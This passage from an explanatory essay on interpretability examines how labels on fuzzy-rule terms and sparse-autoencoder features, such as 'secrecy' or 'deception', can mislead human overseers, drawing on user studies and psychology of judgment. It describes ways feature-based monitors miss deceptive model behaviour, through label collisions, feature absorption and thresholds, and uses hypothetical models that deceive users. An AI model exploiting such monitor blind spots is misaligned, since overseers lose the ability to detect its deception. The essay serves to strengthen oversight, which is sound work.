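In the first row, "long" is always 1 minus "short" and "low" is always 1 minus "high". The original and merged rules therefore agree on every possible batch with a clear winner, so merging the rules can't change accuracy.

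In the second row, training has narrowed both functions, and 40 minutes hardly counts as either short or long. The narrowing may well have improved accuracy. Suppose that 25 of 100 test batches are like this one and do come out pale, and that the original rules classify 92 of the 100 correctly, including these 25. The merged rules get all 25 wrong, so accuracy falls from 92% to 67%. The gap between the functions had come to encode an exception for medium times, which readers could not see from the words. Anyone who concluded from rules 1 and 2 that hot batches always come out dark would have been wrong about a quarter of the batches.

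A simpler check would also have caught this fault. Designers usually require every value to belong to at least one term to a degree of 0.5 or more, and 40 minutes fails that requirement. The logical test has the advantage of examining the rules and how they combine, as well as the separate functions. Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar (2011) emphasise this advantage in *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, which applies the test to the prognosis of a kidney disease.

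*Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011) applied the test to existing classifiers that several learning methods had produced from one benchmark dataset. Some classifiers failed even though they met the usual structural standards for interpretability, such as simple rules. An overseer should therefore not take a short list of plainly worded rules as evidence that the words fit. The same group showed that such failures were avoidable in a companion paper, *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011), by building classifiers that were accurate, simple and consistent with logic.

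Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test treats labels as bare symbols, so swapping "short" and "long" everywhere doesn't change the result. The system in which "high" begins at 95 °C would also pass, as long as "low" had shifted to match. A pass shows that a reader can reason consistently with the labels, but not that the labels are the right words. One later proposal, *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems*, starts from what the words mean in the real world.

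### How many terms a variable should have

Most designers give each variable three to five terms. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar put the upper limit at nine, because users must remember the terms and short-term memory holds only a few items. Researchers apply the same reasoning to the number of conditions in a rule. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which describes a system for analysing images of the digestive tract, still gives seven plus or minus two as the limit for a readable rule.

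This argument is weaker than its wide use suggests. It comes from general research on memory, not from tests of people reading fuzzy rules, and somebody with the rules on a screen does not have to memorise them. A better reason for having few terms is that neighbouring terms must be easy to tell apart. Nine evenly spaced terms between 90 and 140 °C would be only about 6 degrees apart, and a reader would have to know whether "fairly high" meant 121 °C or 128 °C.

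The number of rules also grows quickly. A complete system with *n* inputs and *m* terms per input needs *mⁿ* rules. With four inputs, that is 81 rules for three terms, 625 for five and 6,561 for nine.

### Stages whose outputs need names

Designers can reduce the number of rules by splitting a system into stages. Each stage takes two inputs and produces an intermediate variable, which becomes an input to a later stage. A system with *n* inputs and *m* terms per input then needs (*n* − 1) × *m*² rules. With three terms per input, that is 27 rules instead of 81 for four inputs, and 81 instead of 59,049 for ten.

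Many researchers have claimed that staged systems are easier to interpret because they have fewer rules to read. The fuzzy-systems researcher Luis Magdalena objected that splitting a system into stages helps readers only if the intermediate variables mean something to them. *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar form of the argument, that a split helps when it reflects a division in the real world that people already understand.

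In the dyeing system, a first stage could combine temperature and time into a variable called "heat exposure". A dyer already understands this idea and could check whether the stage computes it sensibly. If the first stage instead combined time and dye concentration into a variable *y*, in whatever way gave the best predictions, the second stage would have rules such as "if *y* is high and the temperature is medium, the yield is high". The reader would have to work back through the first stage to find out what "*y* is high" meant. The system would have fewer rules but would be harder to understand.

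Giving *y* a name would not solve this. If a designer called it "dye uptake", the rules would look easier to read. But if the stage did not compute anything like dye uptake, the name would hide the problem that the letter had made obvious.

### What the user studies tested

Most of the work described so far involved no readers. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), a survey, mentions a graphical tool for understanding fuzzy rules whose developers had not evaluated it with users. The studies that did involve people mainly examined the structure of systems or whether an explanation helped.

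In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009), Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez ran a web poll to evaluate the numerical indices used to measure interpretability. The answers seemed completely different at first, but careful comparison revealed some types of user. The researchers concluded that no single number would be widely accepted and that an index should adapt to the problem and the user.

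The index associated with this work takes six numbers as input: the total number of rules, the total number of conditions, the numbers of rules with one, two, and three or more inputs, and the average number of terms per variable. None of these depends on the words used for the terms, so a system with the terms "low" and "high" would get the same score as an otherwise identical one with "Q7" and "Q8".

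Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, tested whether people understand a fuzzy system's decisions more easily when given a prose explanation. The system classified leaves, and an expert wrote the explanations by hand. The results of a web survey supported the hypothesis, but the study compared having a written explanation with not having one, so it doesn't show whether different wording would have changed readers' views of the same decision.

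Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019) report the most detailed results, in *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*. They asked 25 people at a 2017 conference on fuzzy systems, from doctoral students to professors, to rank the interpretability of three designs for a system that identifies species of iris from four measurements of the flower. The flat design had a single stage. The parallel design had two stages side by side that fed a third, and the serial design had three stages in a row. Each printed card showed one design's structure, membership functions and rules. Participants ranked one set of cards with two terms per variable and another with three. They could give ties, and a rank of 1 means most interpretable.

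| Design | Terms per variable | Rules | Ranked first by | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 16 | 5 of 25 | 2.3 |
| Parallel | 2 | 12 | 19 of 25 | 1.3 |
| Serial | 2 | 12 | 2 of 25 | 2.5 |
| Flat | 3 | 81 | 5 of 25 | 2.4 |
| Parallel | 3 | 27 | 18 of 25 | 1.4 |
| Serial | 3 | 27 | 4 of 25 | 2.2 |

The parallel and serial designs had the same number of rules, but participants clearly preferred the parallel one. With three terms, the serial design had a third as many rules as the flat design but ranked only slightly better. The number of rules therefore explains little of what these experts found readable. Magdalena's argument might explain some of it, since a parallel design could summarise the sepals in one stage and the petals in another, but the study did not test this.

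Participants also ranked how complex each design would be to create. The less complex they found a design, the more interpretable they tended to find it, but the correlation was statistically significant only for the flat design (0.42 with two terms and 0.41 with three). With 25 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate correlations for the other two.

Razak and colleagues later ran an online survey in which 40 people compared pairs of designs for a system that controls a crane. In one pair, the index based on counting rules and conditions gave a flat design 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than either stage of the two-stage design it was paired with. But 21 people found the flat design more interpretable, 11 chose the two-stage design, and 8 rated them equal. In both studies people reported how interpretable a design seemed, but neither study tested whether they could predict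 what the system would do.

Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, built a tool that calculates several of the standard criteria for a set of rules, then tested the criteria with users. Some criteria measured properties that made rules significantly easier to interpret, while others mattered less than the researchers had expected. Earlier studies also found that plausible measures of readability often failed to match what readers reported.

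None of these studies set out to give readers the same rules in different words. The 2017 study came closest, by varying whether people saw a prose explanation. *How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?* (2026), a pilot study on monitoring bipolar disorder and depression, notes that researchers still lack clear guidelines for designing tests with users.

### What carries over to features

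Labels for features can become outdated in the same way as "high". If a developer trains a language model further and keeps using the old dictionary, the dashboard will still show the label "secrecy" even if the feature now responds to something else. The developer could easily make a comparison similar to GM3M by running the same texts through both versions of the model and measuring how much the feature's activations have changed.

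Researchers could also adapt the idea of testing what readers infer from labels. Suppose one feature is labelled "white lies" and another "lying". An overseer would expect "lying" to be active whenever "white lies" is. If "lying" were active on only 30 of 100 texts that activated "white lies", its inactivity on a transcript would be poor evidence that the transcript contained no lies. Failures like this are quite likely, because sparse autoencoders avoid using two features where one will do. This happened with the "sta" feature, which was inactive on "state". An ordinary detection test evaluates one label at a time, so it would not check whether two labels are consistent.

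Magdalena's argument applies when researchers trace how a model gets from input to output through a series of intermediate features. Their explanation is useful only if the features' names describe what the features contribute. A fluent name for a step nobody understands would mislead in the same way as "dye uptake".

Other parts of the fuzzy research apply less well to autoencoders. A reader who doubts the word "high" can plot its membership function against temperature and see that it begins at 95 °C. A feature labelled "secrecy" has no such axis, so a sceptical overseer has to read samples of text. The builders of a fuzzy system can also choose the terms first and restrict how far training may move the functions, whereas people label an autoencoder's features only after it has learned them. Guide Labs comes closest to choosing the terms first, by training a language model around a library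 of named concepts.

*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* combines the two kinds of system. Its method measures how similar a patch of a medical image is to learned examples, called prototypes, and replaces each similarity score with a fuzzy term. A rule might be "if similarity to prototype 12 is high, the patch shows a lesion". "High" has a precise definition here, but it describes only the degree of similarity. The reader still needs to know what prototype 12 looks like, and finding a word for that is the same problem as labelling a feature.

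The limit of nine terms is of little use for a dictionary with millions of entries, but a similar limit might apply to the number of labels an auditor sees on one screen.

The biggest gap in research on fuzzy systems concerns whether a word could alarm or reassure somebody. Researchers had little reason to ask, because terms such as "low", "medium" and "high" are fairly neutral. If a designer renamed the top term for temperature "excessive", the system would make the same predictions and the logical test would give the same result, but a dyer might well stop the batch.

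## Does a broad or a narrow label change the judgment?

A feature dictionary may contain dozens of features labeled "secrecy", or it may divide secrecy among many narrower features. An overseer who reads that a "secrecy" feature was active will probably picture a single component that deals with secrecy. Interpretability researchers have begun to measure how often features share a label, and psychologists have studied how people's estimates change when a category is divided into parts. The two lines of research have had little contact, so much of what follows about overseers is an argument by analogy.

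### Many features under one label

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls the set of all features with the same label a collision cluster. A label collides if its cluster has more than one feature, and it may be accurate for all of them. This is the reverse of a polysemantic neuron, where one component has several meanings.

McCann measures how well a set of labels identifies individual features by calculating its descriptive resolution in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities. If there are *N* features and *n* of them share a particular label, the resolution is

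log₂ *N* − Σ (*n* / *N*) × log₂ *n*

where the sum runs over all the different labels. The first term is the number of bits needed to single out one feature. The sum is the number of bits still missing, on average, after somebody has read the label.

In an invented example, four of eight features are labelled "secrecy", two "flattery", one "code error" and one "Golden Gate Bridge". Identifying one of the eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Half the time, the reader sees "secrecy", which leaves four candidates, and needs 2 more bits. A quarter of the time, the reader sees "flattery", which leaves two candidates, and needs 1 more bit. On average, the missing information is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the labels supply 1.75 of the 3 bits, or 58%.

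McCann applied the formula to 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts had used only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with another feature, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". The labels supplied about 6.65 of the 9.5 bits needed to identify a single feature, or 70%. With the other 2.85 bits missing, someone who has read a label is in effect choosing among about seven features.

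In optional notes, the experts recorded that one "plural nouns" feature was active in "algebra contexts", another in "multiple languages", and others when the model was about to produce "are" or "were". A dashboard that shows only the label would omit these distinctions.

The headline figures make some of the overlap look more serious than it is. The 101 features were spread over 18 sites, each a combination of layer and component type, so a dashboard that also showed the model and site would distinguish many of them. It would not separate the ten features labelled "she", which were all at one site. Many labels in the collection are also about singular and plural words, and McCann thinks Gemma's labels overlap more than Pythia's largely because so many of its annotated features concern similar concepts. A random sample of features might therefore overlap less. The feature counts are also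 inconsistent, since 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, less one duplicate, make 746, not 722.

However, McCann counts only identical labels as collisions, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different, although most readers would learn the same thing from both.

McCann expects language models to give different features the same label at least as often as these experts did, but has not tested this. Exact repeats could be rarer, because automated labels can be much longer than the experts' average of three words. Longer labels would not necessarily make it easier to tell features apart.

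### Why a detection score misses the overlap

A detection test examines one feature at a time. McCann proves that if two features have the same label and are active on the same test texts, any score based only on the label and the activations must be the same for both. The proof is almost trivial. Real features seldom match so exactly, but features with quite different activity can also score highly with the same label.

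If one feature is active on passages about classified documents and another on passages about surprise parties, both could be labelled "secrecy". Suppose the test for the first feature uses ten passages about classified documents and ten random passages. Random passages seldom mention secrets, so a judge given the label "secrecy" could easily classify all twenty correctly. The second feature could get a perfect score in the same way. The label's breadth would lower the first feature's score only if the inactive passages included some about surprise parties. McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, would ensure roughly this.

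A statement such as "the model used a secrecy feature" is best read as "the model used one of the secrecy features". An auditor who finds "secrecy" active in three transcripts may have found three different features. If a developer turns down one secrecy feature and the model still withholds information, the developer has learned little about the others.

### How finely a dictionary divides a concept

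When researchers train a larger dictionary, a feature from a smaller one often splits into several narrower features, as Anthropic's San Francisco feature did. This is called feature splitting.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compare the number of features in an SAE's dictionary with the number of concepts that a layer ideally needs. With too few features, the dictionary misses some concepts or makes one feature cover several. With too many, some features are never meaningfully active, or several stand for the same concept. Nobody has a full list of the concepts for an ordinary language model, so researchers can't simply set the dictionary to the right size.

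A larger dictionary can also make a broad feature less reliable through feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the broad feature's cases. This happened with "state" and the "sta" feature.

The autoencoder's preference for using few features explains why this happens. In an invented layer with two neurons, "lying" is the direction (1, 0) and "kindly meant" is (0, 1). A white lie produces the activations (4, 3), which the autoencoder can represent as 4 × "lying" plus 3 × "kindly meant". A larger dictionary might also include "white lies" as the direction (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can then represent the same activations as 5 × "white lies", using one feature instead of two, which leaves "lying" inactive even though the text contains a lie.

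Zhang and Wang also found that, across autoencoders with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. The features that contributed most to the total activation also tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant. An average label score that counts every feature equally can therefore overstate the quality of the labels an overseer sees most often.

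The breadth of a label can also depend on the labeller's vocabulary. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 neurons in an image classifier twice, using the same method but two different collections of annotated pictures. Two neurons were labelled "plant" with one collection and "potted plant" with the other. The neurons had not changed, so the difference in breadth came from the pictures and their annotations. Sixty of the 123 neurons got very different labels, such as "pool table" and "horse" for the same neuron, so the choice of collection can affect much more than breadth.

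### Why the parts can seem likelier than the whole

A developer could report the same activity under one label, "harmful content", or under several narrower ones. Readers might judge the two reports differently because, as the psychologists Tversky and Koehler propose in *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Two descriptions of one event can therefore get different probabilities.

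In their theory, each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

P(*A*, *B*) = s(*A*) / (s(*A*) + s(*B*))

where s(*A*) is the support for *A*. The key assumption is that naming the parts of a category tends to increase its support. A broad phrase may not bring every case to mind, and a named case may seem more important once somebody has mentioned it.

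Suppose a reviewer estimates the chance that a model's next reply will be harmful. In the table, which uses invented support values, "harmful content" has a support of 20, while its three named parts have 10, 8 and 12, for a total of 30.

| How the question describes the reply | Support for | Support against | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, or harmless | 20 | 80 | 20% |
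| Instructions for a crime, encouragement of self-harm or any other harm, or harmless | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| Harmful content, or a recipe, a translation or anything else harmless | 20 | 100 | 17% |

The reviewer could also judge each kind of harm in a separate question. If the support for "anything else" is 90, 92 and 88 in the three questions, the answers are 10%, 8% and 12%. These answers add up to 30%, but the reviewer gave "harmful content" as a whole only 20%. Tversky and Koehler call this pattern subadditivity.

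The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed its main predictions. Naming the parts of a possibility raised its judged probability, and naming the parts of the alternative lowered it. When there were only two possibilities, their judged probabilities added up to about 100%. When a possibility was divided into several parts, the parts' judged probabilities added up to more than that of the whole. This excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, and larger when the evidence fitted the possibilities well. An auditor who has just read a suspicious transcript might therefore react more strongly to a long list of kinds of deception than an auditor who hasn't.

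*Medicine in words and numbers* reports a similar pattern for medical diagnoses. Participants read case descriptions and judged the probability of each diagnosis on a short or a long list. The totals exceeded 100% for all three cases, even with the short lists, and the excess was greater with the long ones. The excess occurred whether participants answered in words, in numbers or on a scale that combined the two.

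The effect may have a different cause from the one Tversky and Koehler proposed. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a model in which people recall or imagine a few examples, count how many fit, and shift the result slightly towards the middle of the scale because the sample is small. This shift raises low estimates. Suppose five kinds of harm each have a true probability of 4%, so that harm as a whole has a probability of 20%, and the model's settings turn a probability *p* into an average estimate of 0.95*p* + 0.025. Each kind then gets an estimate of 6.3%, for a total of 31.5%, but harm as a whole gets only 21.5%. The gap grows by 2.5 percentage points with each additional part, and experiments have also found that it grows with the number of parts.

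Neither account implies that the lower estimate is right. If 30% of the replies really were harmful, the broad label would have led the reviewer to underestimate the harm, and naming the parts would have corrected the error.

### Fault trees with missing branches

Lists can also mislead by leaving things out. In experiments published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition system, the fuel system and "all other problems".

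One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with three branches missing. Their count for "all other problems" should have been higher by the number of failures the first group assigned to those three branches, but it was higher by only about half that number. Non-mechanics made a much larger error.

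For example, if people with the full tree assign 40 failures to the three branches that the shorter tree omits and 10 to "all other problems", people with the shorter tree should assign 50 to "all other problems". If they make only half that adjustment, they assign 30 to it and the other 20 to the branches they can see.

A dashboard with labels for flattery, evasion and refusal is a little like the shorter tree. An overseer who is asked why a model gave a strange answer may put too much weight on those three explanations. The dashboard may not even have an "other" category to remind the overseer that a dictionary leaves part of the model's activity unexplained.

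Researchers disagreed about why people adjust too little. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. The first, availability, is that causes missing from the list don't come to mind. The second, ambiguity, is that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. The third, credibility, is that the adjustment depends on how much people believe the list and the story that comes with it.

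The third explanation affects whether the reaction counts as a bias. If a reader has good reason to think an expert listed the most important causes, it is sensible to give those causes more weight. An overseer might similarly infer that a developer who lists twelve kinds of deception had a reason to look for them. This inference would be wrong if the twelve labels only reflected the size of the dictionary.

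*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less. But even they failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that the earlier explanations can't fully account for such results. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The final estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect known as partition dependence.

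A simple model treats the final estimate as a weighted average of an equal share and the person's underlying belief. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this general kind. Imagine an overseer whose evidence supports a 30% chance that a strange reply has a harmful cause, and who gives a weight of 0.4 to equal shares and 0.6 to the evidence. If the form offers one harmful and one harmless category, the estimate for harm is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%. The estimate changes if somebody divides either category:

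| Categories on the form | Equal share for all harmful causes | Estimate for harm |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful, three harmless | 25% | 28% |
| One harmful, one harmless | 50% | 38% |
| Three harmful, one harmless | 75% | 48% |

The evidence is the same in each row, and the weights are illustrative. The estimate rises when the labels for harm are narrow and falls when the labels for harmless causes are narrow, so a dictionary that happens to divide one group more finely could affect a reviewer's conclusion.

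In five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence both for separate events and for continuous quantities. People who knew more about a subject showed less of it, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed some, despite knowing a great deal about judging probabilities. An experienced auditor may likewise know a lot about language models but very little about a newly labelled feature.

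Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the wording of a question can suggest how to divide the possibilities, even without a list. Someone with no forecast who is asked "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" may think of two outcomes, yes and no, and start from 50%. If the question is instead "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?", they may think of seven days and start from one in seven.

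In another of their questions, participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, K.T., and learned that the company would hire 10 of 100 applicants. The median estimate of K.T.'s chance of being hired was 40% when the wording suggested a yes-or-no outcome and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants. Wording that suggests more possibilities can also raise the estimate. When participants estimated the chance that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday, thinking of seven separate days raised the mean estimate from 61% to 72%, because five of the seven days are weekdays.

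In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of these studies online with 603 Americans, more than four times as many people as in any of the originals. They found a weaker effect for the weather questions, a sports question and the job applicant, and no consistent effect for a question about whether one company's share price would rise more than any other in a stock index.

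The replication also found no consistent effect on whether people chose a certain $10 or a bet that paid $50 if that company came first. In the original study, 23% of people took the bet when the wording suggested two outcomes and 11% when it suggested thirty, a barely statistically significant difference. The replication did not pay people according to their choices, which may have affected the result. Still, overseers usually have to make a decision, and the evidence that the wording changes decisions is weaker than the evidence that it changes numerical estimates.

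Research on other choices is also mixed. In one experiment, people taking sweets from several bowls spread their choices across the bowls, so the way the experimenters grouped the sweets affected what people took. Ding and Feldman report that one team failed to reproduce this in 2017 and another succeeded in 2024. If auditors spread their time across labels in a similar way, splitting "deception" into ten labels would give it ten shares of their attention instead of one. The sweets experiments alone are not enough to show that auditors do this.

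### When a list of parts reassures people

Dividing a risk into parts can also make it seem smaller. Karmarkar and Kupor told some people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They told others that the risk came from seven kinds of flea, each with its own probability, such as 8% or 10%. The total was the same, but the second group judged infection less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor called this the unlikelihood effect and suggested that small numbers make people think the outcome is unlikely.

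In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original data and found that a minority of participants produced much of the effect. Most people who saw the separate probabilities gave answers near the correct total, but a few gave very low ones. The researchers then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Participants who mentioned the 58% total showed no clear effect, while those who did not mention it showed a large one. Some had averaged the probabilities instead of adding them.

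This result seems to contradict support theory, but the tasks differ. In most support theory experiments, people estimate the probabilities themselves, and each named part gives them another reason to think the event could happen. In the flea experiment, people receive a small number for each part and have to combine the numbers correctly.

A safety report could produce either effect. If it lists seven kinds of deception without figures, deception might seem more likely. If it adds that each of the seven features was active in under 1% of transcripts, a hurried reader might conclude that deception occurred in under 1% of them. The true share could be nearly 7% if the features were active in different transcripts.

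### What people notice in explanations of AI systems

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied whether people can tell if a system has formed a broad concept or made a mistake. Thirty-three people judged what they believed was an AI system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not, but Müller had prepared all the answers by hand. For each scene, participants saw five small pictures that supposedly showed the concept the system had used, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the system had done.

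In one scene, a person was walking on the tracks. The table shows the five kinds of picture set that Müller used to explain scenes like this, and their average ratings across all scenes.

| Type of concept | What the five pictures showed in this case | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalised | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
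| Wrong relation | People walking in various places, on and off the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People with similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants rated the generalised concept lower than the precise one, and no better than a concept that got the action wrong every time. Müller had expected them to like the generalised and precise concepts equally, since anyone on the tracks is in danger whatever they are doing. Participants did notice errors about the tracks, which mattered more for safety.

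Participants also wrote a short name for each concept. Nearly all the names for the generalised and wrong-action concepts mentioned where the people were, but only 37% and 35%, respectively, mentioned what the people were doing. A name such as "person on tracks" fits both concepts, so these participants' labels would often have hidden the difference between a useful generalisation and a consistent mistake.

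Participants may not have noticed the actions, or they may have thought that the pictures in a good concept should be as similar as possible. When they commented on precision, they complained only that concepts were not precise enough. Müller suggests that an explicit phrase such as "being on tracks" might help people recognise a generalisation, but the study did not test this. The participants were also not railway experts, and train drivers pay more attention to what people near the tracks are doing.

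Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of labels, not their breadth. They recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning, and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations made up of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, such as "bed" and "lamp". For each of ten photographs, these participants marked which concepts were present. An on-screen calculator used their answers to score four possible scene types, and participants chose the one they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group saw example pictures and no concepts.

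| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of what was in the photographs, but accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy in the concept groups was calculated from the concepts people had marked, so it partly measured how robust the scoring formula was to their mistakes. The similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that people understood the model equally well with 8 and 32 concepts.

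Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how often explanations of each size matched the model's predictions. Most chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. This limit is better tested than the nine terms that designers of fuzzy systems allow, but it is based mainly on preferences, and the researchers suggest that developers looking for faults might accept more complexity. The labels in this study also named visible objects. Deciding whether "evasion" applies to a reply is harder than deciding whether a photograph contains a bed, so people might manage fewer labels of that kind.

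### One broad label or many narrow ones

No participants in these experiments judged a language model from broad or narrow labels for the same features. The results give good reason to expect that the division matters, but they don't show how much it would change an overseer's decision, or in which direction.

The main danger of a broad label is that it makes the feature seem to cover more than it does, so an overseer may conclude too much from whether the feature is active.

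Narrow labels reduce this danger but make it easier to misjudge the overall size of a problem. Suppose a model deceives users in 3% of transcripts, in six equally common ways, and a large dictionary has an accurate feature for each way. Each feature is then active in 0.5% of transcripts. If the developer lists all six in a report, readers may think there are six separate problems. But if the developer's rule is to investigate any feature active in more than 1% of transcripts, none of the six will trigger a review, whereas a single accurate "deception" feature, active in 3%, would.

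## Does a familiar word create a false sense of understanding?

An auditor who asks why a model refused to hand over a discount code might be told that its "secrecy" feature was active. If "secrecy" only means that the feature tends to be active when a speaker withholds information, this answer adds almost nothing, because the auditor already knew that the model was withholding information. The familiar word still makes the answer sound like an explanation, whereas "feature 20417 was active" would not sound like one.

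Psychologists have tested why such answers satisfy people, though mostly with explanations of human behaviour. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about a related question, whether parts of programs should be named with words for minds.

### Giving a tendency a name

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", and the examiners applaud. Molière is mocking them, since the phrase only renames what it should explain. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether people find an explanation more satisfying when it includes a name like this.

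In one of their four stories, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokes that he should have it. Some participants read that Randy tends to copy other people and obey their commands. Others read that he has "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The researchers had invented this name and used it in all four stories, although the behaviour in the others was quite different, such as trembling and hitting people.

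Three experiments had 160 participants each. Each participant read one story and rated the explanation from 1 (not at all satisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). The experiments differed in how the explanation introduced the tendency.

| Experiment | Wording that both groups read | Mean with the name | Mean without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a tendency to ..." | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| 2 | "a condition that is defined by a tendency to ..." | 4.39 | 3.58 |
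| 3 | "a condition that causes a tendency to ..." | 4.08 | 3.74 as printed, probably about 4.3 |

The name made the explanation significantly more satisfying in the first two experiments, where it accounted for about 7% and 5% of the variation in ratings. It made no significant difference in the third. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause, so the name adds little when the text already mentions a cause.

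The printed mean of 3.74 is probably a misprint, because it doesn't fit the paper's other statistics. According to the text, people found the unnamed explanation significantly more satisfying in the third experiment than in the second, by 0.41 standard deviations. That implies a mean of about 4.3, and a separate test comparing the name's effect in the two experiments implies nearly the same figure. If 3.74 were correct, mentioning a cause would hardly have made the unnamed explanation more satisfying, and the hidden-cause account would lose its best evidence.

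In the first experiment, participants who saw the name also thought the behaviour was more biological (4.08 against 3.50), blamed the person less (4.55 against 5.40), and were more confident that somebody else with the same tendency would act the same way. The difference in blame was not significant in the second experiment, where both groups read about a "condition".

These results show that a name can make an explanation more satisfying without adding information. They don't isolate the effect of familiarity, because nobody had seen the word "Depathapy" before. But it sounds like a disease, and a later study suggests that this mattered.

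### What people keep after forgetting the name

Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people, most of them students. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but accounted for only about 3% of the variation. It also reduced blame and made the behaviour seem more biological, but did not make participants more likely to believe that people with the tendency share a common cause. This fits poorly with the hidden-cause account, because Giffin and colleagues had found that this belief partly explained the name's effect.

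In a second experiment, 133 students read a story and came back a week later to write down what they remembered and answer the questions. Only 5 of the 68 who had seen the name mentioned it, but 72% of the 68 described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25% of those who had read about an unnamed tendency. Some used the names of real conditions, such as kleptomania. Those who had seen the name also remembered more of the story's facts (37% compared with 27%).

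Some effects of the name therefore outlasted people's memory of it. Participants who had seen it still blamed the person less and were still more likely to expect the same behaviour from others. The difference in satisfaction was no longer significant, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference had faded. The researchers calculated that they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a change between the two experiments.

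Aslanov and colleagues suggest that the name led readers to classify the behaviour as a disease and apply what they already knew about diseases. This explanation refines the hidden-cause account more than it contradicts it, since people generally assume that diseases have causes. It also fits feature labels better, because most are ordinary words from subjects that readers know. An auditor may forget whether a feature was labelled "secrecy" or "concealment" but still remember that the model was hiding something.

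### Labels that a community already uses

A label may also gain authority from common use. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) tested this with invented diagnoses. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one of them replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some participants read that mental health experts had accepted this name, while others read that the two colleagues had found no record of the condition and made the name up themselves. Both groups read that nothing else was known about perreptophobia.

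The answer was equally empty in both versions, but participants rated it as better when the name was in common use, even when the story explained that the symptoms occurred together by accident. In that case, common use also made participants more inclined to believe that the symptoms shared a cause, although they had acknowledged that there was none.

Mental health professionals also showed the effect, though it was only just significant (p = 0.039). They generally thought uninformative labels were poor explanations but still preferred the ones in common use. Their preference disappeared when the order of the questions drew their attention to the manipulation, but laypeople's did not. Hemmatian and colleagues report that neither inattention nor the rules of polite conversation could explain the preference.

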